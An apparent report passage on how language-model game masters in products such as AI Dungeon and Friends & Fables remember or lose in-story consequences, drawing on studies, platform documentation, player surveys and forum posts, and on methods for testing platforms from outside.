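A narrator can be harsh without keeping track of earlier consequences. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) analyses a podcast in which an AI game master called Alex the Language Lord was also the main villain. In the last episode of the first season's adventure, the players found Alex apparently defeated by rivals they barely knew, but this was a trick. Alex woke up, set them a nearly unwinnable challenge and quickly defeated them. The players complained during the game that they had no control over the outcome, and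 their severe defeat doesn't seem to have followed from anything they had done. A narrator like this could kill Edda on turn 158 and still fail to keep track of the forty silver she owes Maren.

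## What deployed games and their players show

Friends & Fables is an online role-playing game with a language model as game master. Some of its players have campaigns that last for months and contain hundreds of thousands of messages, according to its *How Franz works* (2025). NCP-Bench, by comparison, stops after 100 turns. Games like this can reveal problems that take months to appear, and their players can report what they want from a narrator. But nobody controls what happens in them, and outsiders often can't see the model's input.

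### Fifteen incidents from a working game

About five testers used the *Orchestrated Reality* system informally over three months. Huang and colleagues then searched the session records and picked out 15 incidents, each traceable to a file and a range of turns. They chose incidents that show the system working, so these can't be used to estimate how often it loses a consequence.

Nine of the incidents show how the system divides a turn among several specialised models, five show how it puts stored facts back into the prompt, and one shows how it updates its files. None of the incidents described in the paper involves a lost or contradicted consequence. The closest to a lasting consequence is an incident in which a character stored an early meeting as a long-term memory, with a note about its effect on later behaviour ("the first companion I could trust"). In another incident, something named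 in the story returned sixteen turns after it was introduced. At 300 tokens a turn, that is under 5,000 tokens, so an ordinary chat history might have been enough to recall it.

Huang and colleagues report only one contradiction, and it comes from outside the catalogue. During a 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved between the left and right hand because the files didn't track such fine details.

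Health, gold and possessions do have entries in the files. The software applies the game's rules, checks the format of each proposed change and who may make it, and shows the player the current values beside the story. Edda's debt to Maren would fit this design well, since it consists of an amount and a creditor. Her crushed hand would need a separate entry, because the narrator couldn't infer from a lower health score that she can't grip a rope.

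Huang and colleagues also ran a pilot that compared a model with no stored state, the same model with the stored facts in every prompt, and the full system. They report no effect size. The pilot covered only one to three scenes of a few turns each, with single runs, and the judge's scores varied too much to support a comparison. Their recall measure combined remembering a fact with not contradicting it, so a narrator that never mentions Edda's hand could still get credit.

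In a planned larger study, each participant will play three 20-minute sessions with the stored world and three without it. The main outcome is a questionnaire about players' experience, so the study could show whether people enjoy a persistent world more, but not how often consequences persist.

### Memory in research prototypes

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) analyses 42 papers, selected from 377 screened records, on game characters and similar agents that use language models. In 25 of the papers (60 per cent), the system puts recent history into the prompt, but only 13 (31 per cent) describe any long-term memory. Nineteen identify long-term consistency as an open problem.

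Mian and colleagues conclude that no system keeps characters coherent across sessions for long. Every paper that presents a method for carrying memory from turn to turn acknowledges that summaries lose detail and characters eventually contradict themselves. This agrees with the experiments on compaction.

In most of the systems, characters also can't access what other characters know or have said. News of Edda's flight from the gate couldn't pass between villagers in such a system unless the game stored it somewhere they could all use. A reputation may therefore fail to spread even if every villager remembers everything.

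These findings describe research prototypes better than commercial games. The search covered three academic databases and left out company reports, and 22 of the 42 papers study simulated agents that players never interact with. The papers date from 2023 to early 2026, so many of the models are old. The fact that 19 papers name a problem doesn't show how often systems fail. Sixteen of the 42 papers had no comparison condition, and the studies with human participants typically had 25 to 30 people and short sessions, which can't show whether a moneylender still remembers a loan the following week.

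### Nine players and an automated game master

Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, asked players whether their choices mattered. Their system runs a simplified version of *Dungeons & Dragons* in which players fight through three rooms to a final boss. Nine experienced volunteers played it and filled in a questionnaire. The table shows how many players chose each answer.

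| Question | No | Rather no | Rather yes | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the story coherent? | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Did the players' choices have an impact? | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Did the game understand the players' intent? | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Eight of the nine players found the story coherent, but six felt that their choices had little or no impact. A test that only counts contradictions would miss this combination.

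Berlaimont and colleagues attribute the low impact partly to the prompt, which contains only a plot summary and the last three phases of play. They also see a conflict between keeping to the original plot and changing it to suit the players. The game does store some older events on its map squares and returns them to the prompt when a player comes near. This works for a smashed chest, which stays in place, but a note about an injured hand, stored where the accident happened, would be missing from the prompt when the character reached a rope elsewhere.

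The survey didn't ask about persistence directly. The game may have lost track of the players' choices, but it may also have misinterpreted them to begin with, as five players thought it did. A fixed route to a final boss also leaves little room for choices. There were only nine players, and even if they were a random sample, six out of nine would be compatible with a true share of about 35 to 88 per cent. The system used older models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini.

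### How two platforms manage memory

*AI Dungeon* combines retrieved memories with a running summary. According to Latitude, the software updates the summary every 15 actions, phases out less important information and compresses the text when it grows too long. In Edda's session, it would update the summary ten times before turn 158, and any of those updates could drop her injury. The separate memory of the accident should still be stored by then, even on a free account, but the software may not retrieve it.

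Players can correct the summary by hand, and the software passes their corrections to the model that writes the next version. But if they change an earlier part of the story, they have to update the summary themselves. AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* recommends that players write important events into the standing plot notes if they want Harbinger, one of the game's models, to keep better track of what has happened.

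Friends & Fables' *Franz 2.0* (2025) describes how the game master, Franz, searches old memories, background notes and character sheets before each reply and copies what seems relevant into short blocks of text. The blocks it creates automatically are set to expire. Franz also rewrites the plot summary every turn and creates a long-term memory every five messages. Players can edit the blocks, the summary and the memories. If each summary builds on the one before, Edda's injury would have to survive 157 rewrites to still be in the summary on turn 158, although the search could also recover it from a long-term memory.

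Players of Friends & Fables complained that characters forgot earlier dealings with them. In October 2025, the company responded by giving characters their 20 most recent memories (*Patch Notes 25.41*, 2025). At one memory per five messages, 20 memories cover at least 100 messages, or 50 turns. If Tobin were in every scene, Edda's lie on turn 17 could drop off his list before turn 70, unless a later memory mentioned it.

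After the narration, other models read it and update the character's stats, location and inventory. Friends & Fables acknowledges that these updates can be wrong and that the search can miss information. Because the updates are based on the narration, a mistake there could erase an earlier consequence. If the narrator left out the injury and had Edda swing up the rope with both hands, the updating models might remove the injury from her character sheet.

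Other platforms are adding similar controls. *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny* (Kim, 2026) reports that Character.AI introduced pinned messages and editable facts about characters in May 2026.

### Testing a platform from outside

Both platforms show players much of what the narrator receives. *AI Dungeon*'s Context Viewer shows which memories the software used. Friends & Fables shows almost everything except its own system instructions and the blocks that the search is about to add. Those new blocks may include the ones that mention Edda's hand, so the tester has to check the display both before and after the reply.

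Recall probes are harder to run. If a platform offers no way to copy a session, the tester has to ask the question in the live game and then remove it. Latitude states that players can undo their last six actions without affecting the stored memories. But the question would trigger a new search of those memories, and its wording could retrieve the accident when the player's line about the rope did not. Friends & Fables saves a player's corrections as lasting instructions, so a probe worded like a correction could change the rest of the campaign.

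The tester also needs to know which model is narrating. *AI Dungeon*'s "Dynamic" options switch at random between models that the company doesn't name, and the mix can change at any time because of experiments. A change in how the game treats Edda's injury could therefore come from a change of model. Even a named model can behave differently from one account to another. *AI Dungeon* gives DeepSeek V4 Flash a context of 2,000 tokens on free accounts and 128,000 on the most expensive ones. At 300 tokens a turn, the smaller context holds six turns and the larger one more than 400, not counting any standing material.

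Results also go out of date quickly. Friends & Fables stopped players from editing memories in June 2025 (*Memories V2*, 2025), allowed it again in August and added the separate character memories in October. A report on any platform should therefore give the date, the subscription level and the memory settings.

Where the input is completely hidden, an easy climb shows only that the product as a whole failed to apply the injury. Control runs still work, because they need only the narration. If the platform has standing notes, the tester can also add the ledger entry for Edda's hand in half of the runs, as in the three-arm test of summaries. Without seeing the input, the tester can't tell whether an improvement means that the injury was missing from it or that the narrator needed a reminder.

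### What complaints cannot establish

In the forum thread *LLMs as a GM*, a player who had completed seven sessions of about two hours each said the model kept asking them what was behind a door, which is for the game master to decide. Correcting the model always worked, but the problem might return an hour later. Another participant minded lost details less because human groups often can't remember their last session either.

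Such posts can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and went unreported. They also can't establish the cause, because a player who writes that the game "forgot" a betrayal has usually seen only the narration.

A lack of complaints is just as hard to interpret. Players may prefer milder outcomes, but they may also have missed the error, corrected it by hand or stopped playing. Corrections can hide failures from the company, because a saved story may contain only the corrected version.

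### What players want

Some players want harsher narrators, and AI Dungeon made the original Wayfarer model in response to their complaints. According to the company's model guide, many paying users choose Wayfarer Small 2, a free model, for its higher stakes and chance of death. The guide also offers Hearthfire for quiet, low-stakes scenes and explains how to make Wayfarer Small 2 kinder. So there is some demand for both harsh and gentle narrators, but the company gives no figures and is promoting its own products.

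Wanting danger is also different from wanting consequences to last. A player may enjoy a brutal fight but not care about forty silver borrowed last week, while a player of a gentle village story may care a great deal whether Tobin remembers the lie.

For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and role-play apps, and drew their main findings from the eight whose interviews focused on memory. Several wanted a character to act on the past without announcing it. One described a character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. Tobin keeping hold of the reins would be a similar use of memory.

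The interviews also show that remembering can reduce a story's tension. In one role-play, a companion abandoned a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user because it remembered that the user was afraid of thunder. This narrator would pass a recall probe, and a better memory system might make such interruptions more frequent. Guo and colleagues caution that their interviews don't measure how common any of these preferences are.

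Players' stated preferences may also differ from what keeps them playing. Latitude chooses the models for its Dynamic options partly by how much people play and whether they come back. This would favour lenient narrators if players tend to leave after a serious loss, even when they ask for higher stakes, and harsh narrators if real danger brings them back. The company doesn't disclose which models it uses, so outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger.
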